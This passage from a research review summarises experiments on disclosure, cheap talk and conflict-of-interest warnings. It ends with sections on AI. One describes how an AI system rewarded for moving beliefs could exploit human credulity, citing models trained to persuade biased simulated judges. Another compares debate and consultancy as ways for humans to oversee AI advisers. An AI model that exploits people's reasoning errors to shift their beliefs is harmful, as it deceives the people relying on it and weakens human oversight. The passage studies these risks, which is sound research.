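The drop from 0.58 to 0.47 was statistically significant, but the rise from 0.64 to 0.69 was not. Receivers were least sceptical when scepticism would have meant ranking themselves fourth or fifth. Being flustered by thinking about their own intelligence doesn't explain this, because they reasoned at least as well as usual when the answer was pleasant. They lost a modest amount by falling short of the sceptical guess when it was unwelcome, an average of €1.35 per game out of a possible €5, compared with €1.19 in the matching games where ranks meant nothing.

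Hagenbach and Saucet interpret this as people being sceptical when it suits them. Honest overconfidence could produce much the same results. About 29% of the messages from senders who wanted a guess near first didn't follow the pattern that makes the sceptical reading exactly right, so a receiver who sincerely believed she had done well could reasonably doubt that she had come last. People who had rated themselves highly before the games were less sceptical of flattering senders and more sceptical of unflattering ones. Under either explanation, people are easier to mislead in a direction they already favour.

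### Several facts, or one fact in twenty pieces

Companies usually have more than one thing to disclose, which ought to help the receiver. If a company sells in Boston and New York but presents figures only for New York, investors can wonder about Boston. In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) tested whether people notice such gaps by having 120 students in Maryland play 50 rounds without feedback.

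Half of them played the ordinary game with a single number, and the results closely matched those from Harvard. Receivers guessed 2.25 after silence, but the hidden numbers averaged 1.79. In the other half, each sender had two numbers, drawn independently, and could show both, one or neither. The receiver guessed each number separately.

When senders had two numbers, they disclosed 33% of the bad ones (1s and 2s), compared with 17% in the ordinary game. They expected receivers to be more suspicious of a hidden number if the other was visible. They predicted an average guess of 1.75 in that case, compared with 1.97 if both were hidden.

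Receivers still overestimated a number hidden next to a visible one, guessing about 2.6 when such numbers averaged 1.83. They also gave a sizeable chance to the hidden number being the higher of the two, which was true only about 13% of the time. They seem to have treated the decisions to show one number and hide the other as unrelated, even though the same sender had made both. A blank beside a disclosed number is hard to miss, so receivers' mistakes in the ordinary game probably don't come from overlooking silence.

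The senders' mistake helped the receivers. Because senders overestimated how suspicious receivers would be, they revealed more than their own interests required. In several of the card games, however, Hagenbach and Perez-Richet found that senders underestimated receivers' scepticism.

When the law requires disclosure, receivers may still need to draw inferences, because senders can choose how to present the facts. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) tested this in the laboratory in *Complex Disclosure*. Each sender had to report a number from 1 to 10 truthfully, but could break it into as many as 20 smaller numbers that the receiver had to add up. If receivers assumed that a long sum hid a low number, all senders except those with the lowest number would keep their reports simple. Senders would then have used five numbers or fewer at least 90% of the time, but they did so less than half the time.

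Senders with low numbers came to favour long sums, while senders with high numbers came to favour short ones. Even in the second half of the experiment, senders with middling numbers used sums of 15 or more numbers about a third of the time. This benefited senders because receivers guessed too high when the number was low or middling, and kept doing so even though they saw the correct answer after every round.

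The cause seems to differ from the one in the silence experiments. Receivers' stated beliefs showed that they knew which senders used long sums but overrated their own arithmetic. A statistical model fitted their guesses well whether it assumed overconfidence or naivety about senders, so the evidence for overconfidence comes from those stated beliefs. Overconfidence would help explain why feedback had so little effect, because people are often slow to accept bad news about their own ability.

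### Silence in markets

The equilibrium view did better in some of the earliest experiments, which resembled financial markets. In 1989, Robert Forsythe, Mark Isaac and Thomas Palfrey had sellers decide whether to disclose the quality of an asset before buyers bid against one another for it. Over time, the quality of undisclosed assets and the prices buyers paid for them both fell, as unraveling predicts, though Deversi and colleagues note that this took a good deal of repetition. Farina and Leccese attribute the early failures to unsophisticated buyers, which may be why Eyster and Rabin could find support for their theory of neglect in the same experiment.

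These markets differed from the Harvard game in too many ways to say which difference mattered. Several buyers competed, and they had to decide how to bid as well as what silence meant. Jin and colleagues point out that auctions leave room for other biases to affect disclosure. The Harvard game is a cleaner test of what one person infers from silence, but the auctions may be a better guide to markets where experienced traders repeatedly buy similar things.

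Disclosure can be incomplete even when receivers aren't naive. In an experiment by Volker Benndorf, Dorothea Kübler and Hans-Theo Normann, people played workers who could pay to disclose their productivity, and a computer responded to their choices by a fixed rule. Workers, especially the less productive ones, still disclosed less than the theory predicts. Since the computer couldn't be naive, some of the missing disclosure must have come from the workers' own mistakes or preferences.

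The same problem affects evidence from real markets, where researchers can often see who stayed silent but not what anyone inferred from the silence. Film is one of the few markets with evidence about the audience. Studios sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first, and they tend to do this with weaker films. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found signs that cinemagoers don't fully account for this, according to Jin and colleagues. A studio can hardly claim not to know its own film, so ignorance is not a plausible excuse for its silence. But researchers can't tell from box-office takings what individual viewers believed, and some viewers may not care what critics think.

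The lower an English café's hygiene rating, the less often its owner displays it, much as senders do in the laboratory. But in Maricopa County, almost half of the unposted hygiene grades would have been As, so a receiver who had learned from the Harvard game to expect the worst would do badly. How suspicious receivers should be of silence depends on why the senders in a particular market keep quiet.

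Silence was a better guide to quality with food labels. Alan Mathios found that American producers of salad dressing tended not to disclose fat content voluntarily when it was high. Many other groceries carried no nutritional information until the law required it. This pattern could arise because shoppers are too trusting or because some shoppers don't care about fat, and the labels alone aren't enough to tell which.

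Whether people learn to interpret such silence depends on what they find out after buying. Someone whose cereal goes soft or whose T-shirt fades gets feedback similar to what corrected receivers at Harvard. Jin and colleagues contrast these cases with the fat in a salad dressing and the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen, which customers can't easily judge even after the meal.

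## How far people believe claims that cannot be checked

In a disclosure game, a sender who sees a 2 can hide it but can't call it a 5, whereas in cheap talk he can, and the receiver knows this. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) tested how much senders reveal and receivers believe in cheap talk. A computer showed the sender one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. He told the receiver which number he had seen, truthfully or not, and she chose an action from 1 to 9. She earned most if her action equalled the true number. He earned most if her action exceeded it by a set amount, called the bias, which both players knew. The participants, mostly UCLA undergraduates, met a new partner every round, switched roles at random and saw the true number at the end of each round.

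The biases were 0.5, 1.2, 2 and 4. In the most informative equilibrium, the sender tells the exact truth at 0.5. At 1.2 he reveals only whether the number is above 3, and at 2 only whether it is a 1. At 4 his messages carry no information, so the receiver should choose 5 whatever he says. Cai and Wang compared these predictions with behaviour by means of correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

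| Bias | Number and message (predicted / actual) | Message and action (predicted / actual) | Number and action (predicted / actual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.54 | 0 / 0.21 |

Every correlation fell as the bias grew, as the theory predicts. But at every bias above 0.5, messages revealed more, and receivers relied on them more, than equilibrium allows. The published version, *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006), is named after this second finding.

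Receivers didn't always get closer to the truth when senders said more and receivers believed more. At biases of 1.2 and 2, receivers' actions tracked the number slightly less well than predicted, because senders and receivers often misjudged each other. Receivers ended up too low when they subtracted the bias from an honest message, and too high when they believed an exaggerated one.

Average payoffs stayed close to the equilibrium prediction. At a bias of 4, players earned 51.4 points on average, against 50.5 in equilibrium. But senders gained at receivers' expense, earning 7.4 points more than predicted while receivers earned 5.8 less. Receivers did better in a further session where mistakes reduced payoffs less. At the two middle biases they earned about four points more than in equilibrium, so receivers can also benefit when senders reveal more than predicted.

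### Credulous receivers or honest senders

As with silence, the right response depends on what senders actually did, and these senders' messages did carry information. Cai and Wang counted the true numbers behind each message in the 580 rounds with a bias of 4:

| Message | Rounds | Average true number | Average action | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
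| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 0.6 |

Receivers were right to respond to the messages, but they responded too strongly. A "9" justified an action of 6 instead of 5, but receivers chose 6.6. They did worst after a "5". Many senders with a 1 added the bias and said "5", so a "5" indicated a lower number than a "3" did.

Over all 580 rounds, the average action was 5.59 and the average number was 4.95, so receivers overestimated by 0.64 on average. If they had believed every message, their actions would have averaged 7.18 and the overestimate would have been 2.23. They avoided about 70% of the error that complete belief would have caused. An audience that was 29% naive and otherwise right on average would have produced the same overestimate. *A Laboratory Test of the No-Policy-Bias Implication of the Crawford-Sobel Game* points out that senders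 can't shift the average action in equilibrium, yet they did in every version of the experiment.

Earnings separate the two explanations more clearly. In one session, people played 31 rounds at a bias of 4, and Cai and Wang worked out what different policies would have earned a receiver against the senders she actually faced:

| Receiver's policy | Average points |
|---|---|
| Believe every message | 58.2 |
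| What receivers actually did | 65.7 |
| Ignore every message and choose 5 | 71.6 |
| Best response to these senders | 76.6 |

Receivers would have gained eleven points by responding to the messages in the best way, and even ignoring the messages would have gained them six. The five-point difference between the last two rows is how much the senders' candour could have helped a receiver who interpreted it correctly. Some of the shortfall comes from erratic choices, but the overestimates show that much of it came from believing the messages too much.

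Receivers didn't learn to do better, although they saw the true number every time. They earned 67.8 points on average in the first five rounds and 61.6 in the last six. At Harvard, similar feedback almost eliminated the error about silence. Feedback may have helped less here because a "9" could come from an honest sender or any of several kinds of exaggerator, so being misled by one "9" taught the receiver little about the next. Receivers did become less gullible in a 2001 experiment by Andreas Blume and colleagues, which lasted 60 rounds and showed everyone a summary of how the whole group had played.

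Cai and Wang also checked whether receivers were deferring to someone who knew more. In another session, the sender's own information was sometimes wrong, which should have given receivers less reason to defer, but the results hardly changed.

### Mostly exaggeration that stops short

Most of these senders were not very honest. When the bias was 4 and the number was below 9, only 16% of messages were true. The false messages still carried information because senders often exaggerated less than they could have. If a sender with a 1 says 5, he is lying, but the receiver can still infer that he probably doesn't have a 9.

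Level-k theory, in which people start from the literal truth and reason a step or two beyond it, predicts this pattern. Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, looked for it with Caltech students, using numbers from 1 to 5 and biases of 0, 1 and 2. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated the experiment with 118 students in Taipei. These are the shares of senders at each level:

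| Sender | UCLA | Caltech | Taipei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0: tells the truth | 6% | 18% | 14% |
| Level 1: adds the bias | 25% | 25% | 39% |
| Level 2: exaggerates further | 31% | 25% | 47% |
| Equilibrium play or best response to actual receivers | 13% | 32% | not estimated |
| No clear pattern | 25% | left out | left out |

The levels are hard to tell apart near the top of the scale, where everyone except the honest senders reports the highest number. The Caltech column combines two versions of the experiment. Only one of 17 senders was consistently honest when partners changed, compared with a third when partners stayed the same for the whole session, so some of the honesty was probably meant to build a relationship with the partner.

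A camera recorded where the Caltech senders looked. They spent about five times as long on the payoffs for the true number as on those for any other number, which suggests that they started from the truth and gave little thought to the view of someone who didn't know it. Their pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, which could be a sign of guilt or of mental effort. Guilt can't fully explain the senders' behavior, because at a bias of 2, those who looked most at the receiver's payoffs told larger lies than the others.

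At that bias, receivers at Caltech earned 80.6 points on average. They would have earned 80.8 in the equilibrium where they ignore every message, so misreading the messages cancelled out what they gained from the information in them. The best response to a "5" was to choose 3, and receivers went somewhat higher, which means they trusted the senders slightly too much. In Taipei, receivers again chose about 3.4 on average after a "5", but the best response there was 4, so the same degree of trust was slightly too little with those senders.

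The students in Taipei then played a simpler game, with numbers from 1 to 3 and a bias of 1. In theory, messages should again have carried no information. Hsieh and Wang's counts imply that receivers chose 1.86 on average. The true numbers averaged 1.96, and the best responses would have averaged 1.88, so receivers were not credulous on average and, if anything, were a little too sceptical. But their individual choices were erratic, and they earned only 75.9 points, compared with the 80.8 they would have earned by choosing 2 every time. They had already played 20 rounds of the harder game, so practice may have helped as much as the simpler rules.

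### Why senders reveal more than they should

Senders may reveal too much because they dislike lying or because they haven't thought far enough ahead. In the first case, they should continue to do so as they gain experience, but in the second, they should reveal less as their reasoning improves. Evidence supports both explanations. In his 2005 experiments, Uri Gneezy found that people lie less when the lie costs the other person more, and that some people give up a gain they would have taken if it hadn't required a lie.

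Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tried to separate the motives by having the same people in Hong Kong do several tasks. In the main one, the sender learned whether a colour was blue or green and could say "blue", "green" or "either". The receiver then chose one of three actions:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue: sender / receiver | 80 / 80 | 10 / 10 | 50 / 50 |
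| Green: sender / receiver | 30 / 10 | 10 / 80 | 50 / 50 |

If the receiver believed what she heard, a sender with green would get 30 instead of 10 by saying "blue". In equilibrium, she therefore learns nothing and chooses the safe option, Z.

Senders worked in pairs. Before choosing a message, each told his teammate what he expected the receiver to do after each possible message, and why. The computer then sent one teammate's chosen message, so each had a reason to explain his thinking fully. In another task, each person rolled two computerised dice and was asked to report the lower roll. People earned more for a higher report, whatever the dice had shown, so only a dislike of lying would stop someone from reporting a 6.

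The senders revealed too much about the colour, but in the great majority of cases their truthful messages were also the ones that would earn them the most if their expectations about the receiver were right. Honesty about the dice poorly predicted honesty with a receiver. Senders knew whether a round would count towards the receiver's pay, and this made no detectable difference, so kindness doesn't seem to explain their candour either. Lafky and colleagues conclude that limited strategic thinking is the main cause.

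The design makes that conclusion somewhat more likely. When the colour was blue, both players wanted X, so a sender who expected the receiver to believe him could tell the truth without losing anything. A game in which the truth always hurts the sender would give conscience more chance to affect what senders say. However, in a third task, senders announced their next move in a game of pure conflict, where giving away information could only hurt them, and they didn't reveal too much.

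People can tell the truth in order to deceive. Lafky and colleagues cite work by Matthias Sutter, who found that many senders told the truth because they expected the receiver to disbelieve it.

### Free text instead of numbers

Experiments that let a sender say only a number may distort what he would naturally say. In ordinary language he could be vague, as Crawford and Sobel's equilibrium requires, instead of inflating an exact figure. In *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) expected people to stay closer to equilibrium if they could write freely. They had 74 people in Pittsburgh play a game with hidden numbers from −100 to 100. Half of the sessions used a number slider and half an open text box.

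The opposite happened. The correlation between the true number and the receiver's action was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with numbers. Their estimates imply these average distances between her action and the truth, which can be set against the equilibrium:

| Bias | Number slider | Free text | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 37 | 30 | 41 |
| 80 | 50 | 47 | 50 |

When the bias was smaller, receivers came closer to the truth than they would have in equilibrium, especially with text. This supports the view that they responded sensibly to senders who told them more than theory predicts. When the bias was larger, relying on the messages helped them little or not at all. Everyone played with the larger bias first, so practice may explain part of the difference.

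The text box helped senders and receivers avoid outcomes that were bad for both, but senders gained more from it. At the larger bias, it was worth $1.16 a round to senders and a statistically insignificant $0.14 to receivers.

### When senders announce a rule

The experiment by Fréchette and colleagues seems at first to contradict all this, because they report that senders who can lie convey too little information and those who can't lie convey too much. A sender knew whether a ball was red or blue and wanted the receiver to guess red. Two of the three balls in the urn were blue. He first announced a rule for what he would say, and the probability that he had to follow it was 20%, 80% or 100%. The correlations between the ball and the receiver's guess were:

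| Chance that the rule binds | Sender can lie (predicted / actual) | Sender can't lie (predicted / actual) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 / 0.09 | 1.00 / 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.50 / 0.21 | 0.57 / 0.78 |
| 100% | 0.50 / 0.21 | 0.50 / 0.67 |

The pattern they describe holds when the rule is likely to bind. It reverses in the first row, which is closest to ordinary cheap talk and ordinary disclosure. There, senders who could lie conveyed slightly too much information, as at UCLA, and senders who couldn't lie conveyed too little, as at Harvard.

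Receivers understood that the rules mattered. With a 20% chance that the announced rule would bind, receivers who heard "red" guessed red 97% of the time if the sender couldn't lie and 37% of the time if he could. Even 37% was too high, because the messages were so uninformative that an ideal receiver would have guessed blue every time.

The experiment also gives unusually direct evidence that people rely on the literal meaning of a message. Because the sender announced his rule, Fréchette and colleagues could calculate how likely the ball was to be red after each message. A rational receiver would use only that probability. But at the same probability, receivers were 11 to 18 percentage points less likely to guess red if the message said "blue". They could see the sender's rule, so ignorance of his strategy can't fully explain why they took his words literally.

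### Investors and their analysts

Wang and colleagues compare their senders to Henry Blodget, an analyst at the bank Merrill Lynch during the internet boom. Merrill graded shares from 1 for "buy" to 5 for "sell", and from 1999 to 2001 Blodget never gave an internet share a 4 or a 5. When the bank was seeking business from a company called LifeMinders, he rated its shares 2 for the short term and 1 for the long term. He kept those ratings as the price fell from over $22 to about $4, while privately telling colleagues that the company was worthless. Regulators later fined him and banned him from the industry for life.

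An investor who knew that Blodget never used the bottom two grades could have read his 3 as a warning. In *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?* (2007), Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar found that large investors discounted analysts' recommendations in this way, while small investors followed them literally. After a "hold", for instance, large investors tended to sell and small ones did not.

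This is close to the mixed audience of naive and sophisticated investors that Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani assume. It also shows that the laboratory results aren't due only to small stakes and unfamiliar games. But trade size is only a rough sign of who is trading. Large investors may also have had better information of their own rather than a better understanding of analysts' motives, though in either case the people who took the advice literally were those least able to check it.

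### A sender with no aversion to lying

People's trust in these experiments was partly justified by how other people behave. That justification disappears if a sender doesn't mind lying and keeps reasoning past the first step or two. In the UCLA data, at a bias of 4, a sender earned most by sending "7" when the number was 1 and "9" otherwise. If all senders did this and receivers responded to each message as the students did, receivers would choose 6.25 on average, when the average number is 5. That overestimate of 1.25 is about twice what it was with human senders.

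Even a receiver who had learned the best response to human senders would be misled. She would choose 4 after a "7" and 6 after a "9", so her choices would average 5.6. The whole error in that average would come from the 1s, because when people send a "7" the number averages about 4, while this sender sends a "7" only when the number is 1.

He would have good reason to behave this way. Against the receivers in that session, a sender who always told the truth would have earned 22.8 points a round, and one who always chose the best message would have earned 50.3. Actual senders earned 37.4. An AI system trained with rewards for moving people's beliefs faces the same kind of gap between the reward it gets and the most it could get. If Lafky and colleagues are right that people reveal too much mainly because they reason too little, greater skill would be enough to close that gap, unless something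 else in the system's training made it honest.

Early evidence suggests that language models can learn to exploit an audience's particular errors. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained small models to argue the prosecution's case in historical trials. Models that practised on simulated judges with various biases later shifted beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than models that practised only on judges who followed Bayes' rule. The judges were language models, so the result doesn't show how far people would believe the trained models.

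## Whether warnings and competing senders correct the error

Receivers in the cheap-talk experiments knew exactly how biased the sender was and still believed him too much. Outside the laboratory, people often don't know that an adviser has something to gain, and regulators usually respond by requiring him to disclose it. *The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, observes that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure. Disclosure would correct the error if people believed biased advisers only because they didn't know about the bias.

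### Warning people about an adviser

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this with 147 students and six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators received the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more the closer their estimate was to its true value. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more the further the estimate was above the true value, and some of their estimators saw a note disclosing this in large bold type just below the suggestion.

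Cain gives the full results in a doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*:

| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Exaggeration above the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
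| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators moved about $2.50 further from the advice, a difference that could be due to chance, but the advisers' suggestions rose by $4. Estimators earned less with disclosure and advisers earned more, though both differences narrowly missed statistical significance.

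However, the coin estimates are poor evidence of systematic error. People tended to undervalue the jars, which held $18.16 on average, so the estimators who got the most inflated advice were almost exactly right on average. They earned less because their individual guesses were further from the true values.

A second experiment, with 261 people and four houses near the campus, avoided this problem. Advisers had all the information that estimators had, plus tax valuations and the prices of similar houses. Each pair stayed together for four rounds, and advisers had to write the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average:

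| Average | No conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's exaggeration | $1,142 | $31,351 | $51,562 |
| Estimator's discount from the suggestion | $614 | $11,216 | $25,609 |
| Estimate | $202,529 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.86 | $2.67 | $2.98 |

This time the warning clearly worked on the estimators, who took off about 50% of the exaggeration when they knew about the conflict and 36% when they didn't. If advisers had exaggerated no more than before, the exaggeration left in the estimates would have fallen from about $20,000 to $16,000. But advisers exaggerated more, and it rose to about $26,000. The rise in the average estimate could be chance, but estimators' pay fell by more than a third, a statistically significant drop.

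When Sunita Sah, who studies conflicts of interest, repeated the house experiment, advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure, but she found little or no sign that disclosure affected the people they advised. The evidence that disclosure makes advice more biased is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leaves people worse off.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examine two reasons for the extra exaggeration. The first is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser inflates his advice because he expects his client to discount it. The second is moral licensing, in which he feels less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

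The strategic reason fits Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani's model of a mixed audience. In that model, the sender exaggerates more when a smaller share of the audience is naive, so the average error stays the same but the mean squared error grows. The house results look much like this, since the average estimate didn't change significantly but accuracy got worse. The model doesn't include moral licensing, which would make the outcome worse than the model predicts.

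### Why knowing about a bias isn't enough

Even when the sender can't respond to a warning, the receiver may not be able to use it. Cain and Don Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States. Each student first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read that it came from someone who wanted their answer to be too high, some that he wanted it too low, some that he might want either, and some that the number was random. Accurate answers improved their chances of winning $100. The students' answers shifted strongly towards the suggested numbers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

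Jurors have the same difficulty even when the sender's motive is obvious. In a mock trial that Cain describes, the plaintiff asked some jurors for $15 million to $50 million and others for $50 million to $150 million. The median awards were $15 million and $50 million, respectively, although the judge had told jurors that lawyers' recommendations weren't evidence.

A disclosed conflict also shows which way an adviser is likely to lean, but not how far. Estimators in the house experiment knew that their advisers wanted high estimates, but could not have known that the average exaggeration was over $50,000. People may also decide that a warning doesn't apply to them. Cain cites research in which many patients accepted that gifts and payments might influence doctors in general, but few could imagine their own doctor being influenced.

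In work by Sah and colleagues, disclosing a conflict of interest often increased the pressure to follow advice even when it reduced trust in the advice. Cain suggests this happens because, once a client knows what her adviser wants, turning him down means openly refusing to help him. If a doctor mentions that he earns a fee for each patient who joins a trial, a patient may trust his recommendation less and still find it harder to say no. If she then agrees because of that pressure, she has discounted his advice correctly but acted against her own judgement, so better inference wouldn't help her.

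Disclosure has done better in other experiments. Sah found in 2018 that advisers in some contexts gave less biased advice when they had to disclose conflicts of interest. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that some studies find perverse effects, while others suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce them. They doubt that the positive results carry over to medicine, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas a doctor may sincerely believe in the drug she is paid to promote.

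Cain expects disclosure to help people who already know how much to discount, such as institutional investors and experienced lawyers. This fits the evidence on share recommendations, which large investors discounted and small investors took literally. Less experienced people might learn with enough practice. Estimators who were shown the true values showed no sign of learning, but they had only three rounds of this feedback with the coins and two with the houses, far fewer than the Harvard receivers who learned to interpret silence.

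### A rival with the opposite interest

An alternative to teaching the receiver to doubt a sender is to let someone else contradict him. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when such competition brings out the truth, assuming that the parties can withhold evidence but not falsify it. A sophisticated receiver who knows what the parties want may not need competition, because it is enough that she is suspicious when they withhold evidence. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition alone isn't generally enough to protect an unsophisticated receiver, but that it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

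The game with numbers from 1 to 5 shows how. Suppose a naive receiver guesses 3 whenever she sees no number. A seller wants a high guess, a rival wants a low one, and both can prove what the number is:

1. If the number is 4 or 5, a guess of 3 is too low for the seller, so he shows it.
2. If the number is 1 or 2, a guess of 3 is too high for the rival, so he shows it.
3. If the number is 3, neither gains by showing it, but the receiver's guess is already correct.

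The receiver is never wrong, even though she hasn't considered anyone's motives, because any mistake she could make would hurt one of the two senders, who would then correct it. Gentzkow and Kamenica's general condition is that, whatever the truth is, some sender must want it known.

A second sender who also wanted a high guess would not help her, because both would hide a 1 or a 2. The rival must also have proof. If he has it only half the time, half of the low numbers stay hidden, and her average guess rises to 3.3, above the true average of 3. If the seller lacks proof equally often, some high numbers stay hidden too, and her average guess returns to 3. She is still often wrong because she lacks information, but her guesses are no longer too high on average.

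A rival may also stay quiet because disclosure is expensive, as in Kartik, Lee and Suen's model. Even when a rival does disclose evidence, the argument depends on the receiver understanding it. If a rival produces a 300-page audit to prove that a company is failing, a small investor may not be persuaded.

### Competing for the same customer

Many business rivals aren't opposed in this sense. Two cafés each want customers to think well of their own kitchen, and may know little about the other's. Sheth (2019) tested this kind of competition in *Disclosure of information under competition*, using the same numbers and payoffs as the Harvard disclosure game. The 173 participants, in Nottingham, played 30 rounds without feedback.

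In the competitive version, each of two senders had his own number. The receiver guessed both numbers and said which sender she preferred. A computer picked that sender with 75% probability and the other with 25%. Only the sender it picked earned anything, and the receiver's pay depended on her guess of his number. This gave her a reason to prefer a sender who showed his number, and so gave senders a reason to show theirs.

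| | One sender | Two competing senders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 2s that senders showed | 25% | 41% |
| Share of 3s that senders showed | 71% | 85% |
| Average hidden number | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.29 | 2.23 |
| Overestimate after silence | 0.44 | 0.62 |

Competition increased disclosure, and receivers earned significantly more. When one sender showed a 2 or higher and the other stayed silent, receivers chose the first more than 90% of the time. Silence now implied a lower number than before, but receivers' guesses about hidden numbers hardly changed, so they overestimated them by more. Sheth had expected receivers to be more suspicious of a blank when they saw it beside the other sender's number, but this made no significant difference.

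The formula for the naive share gives 38% with one sender and 45% with two. Sheth's figures imply that receivers overestimated by about 0.2 in both versions, averaged over all the numbers, shown and hidden. Receivers gained from competition because senders told them more and they could favour the senders who did, rather than because they guessed the hidden numbers better. As defined for the hygiene ratings, lost information fell and the systematic error stayed about the same.

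Even that gain isn't guaranteed. Sheth describes an auction experiment by Penczynski and Zhang in which competition also led sellers to disclose more. But buyers' bids still didn't account for what sellers had left out, and buyers ended up no better off.

When nobody can check senders' claims, competition may just inflate them. In *Communication in context*, Casella, Kartik and colleagues had senders promise a receiver a share of $10. The receiver could then play, or take $2 and leave. If she played, the sender could give her any amount, regardless of his promise. In some sessions she dealt with one sender, and in others she chose between two.

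Over all rounds in the laboratory, the average promise was $4.90 with one sender and $5.90 with two. The amounts that senders gave didn't rise significantly, nor did the amounts that receivers expected or their willingness to play. A promise of $6 from a competing sender meant about the same as a promise of $5 from a single one. Receivers allowed for the extra dollar without any feedback, whereas estimators in the house experiment didn't fully allow for the extra exaggeration. Perhaps it is easier to guess how generous a stranger will be than how much he has inflated the price of a house, because an even split is an obvious standard for generosity.

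Competition can also discourage advisers from exaggerating if clients can go elsewhere. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also used jars of coins, but with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make advice worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Whether competition protects clients depends on their discovering who misled them, which is easier when the advice is about a jar of coins than about a medical treatment.

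### AI advisers that argue with each other

Researchers have proposed a similar remedy, called debate, for supervising AI systems that know more than their human supervisors. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a human judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer the experimenters assign and the judge can question it. Debate comes close to meeting Milgrom and Roberts's condition, because whichever answer is true, one debater has an interest in showing it. But debaters can lie, so debate also depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

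Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested both methods on claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones, and analysed 448 sessions of each kind. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o that could cite reference sources. Judges' accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points under debate, to 70.1%, and fell by 1.3 points under consultancy, to 60.0%. The fall came from the judges with mainstream views, who lost 7.5 points after listening to a single adviser, while the sceptics gained 5.

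*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used subjects that few people know well, such as nuclear fusion and the history of supersonic flight. Copies of a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, argued the cases. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant gain, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The study had 507 human participants across five experiments, and the percentages suggest that about 92 of them judged these debates and about 80 were in the consultancy condition.

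The debate group in that study started ten points below the other group, and below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. By a rough calculation, the nine-point gap between the groups' final scores could be due to chance. The COVID-19 study is stronger evidence that debate works better than consultancy, because its two groups started within two points of each other and the ten-point gap between their final scores was statistically significant.

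Debate seems to work best when the debaters have evidence to point to. Carro and colleagues review earlier experiments in which debate helped judges when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but gave less consistent results when they had no such advantage. In consultancy, where the judge hears from a single adviser, the judge may never see the relevant evidence. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, report that many judges' errors in one earlier consultancy study arose because the adviser obscured relevant evidence, which an opponent would have had a reason to bring up.

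### How often the adviser is wrong

Consultancy may be an unfair comparison. The experimenters make the adviser defend the wrong answer about half the time, and an AI system that people actually use may be right far more often. The results that Rahman and colleagues report can be regrouped to show how much this matters:

| Single adviser's position | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
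| Right | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 230 | 61% | 37% |

Judges ended up agreeing with the adviser 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. They could tell the difference to some extent, but a wrong adviser still misled many of them. If q is the share of questions on which the adviser is right, and judges respond as they did here, their accuracy will be

0.84 × q + 0.37 × (1 − q)

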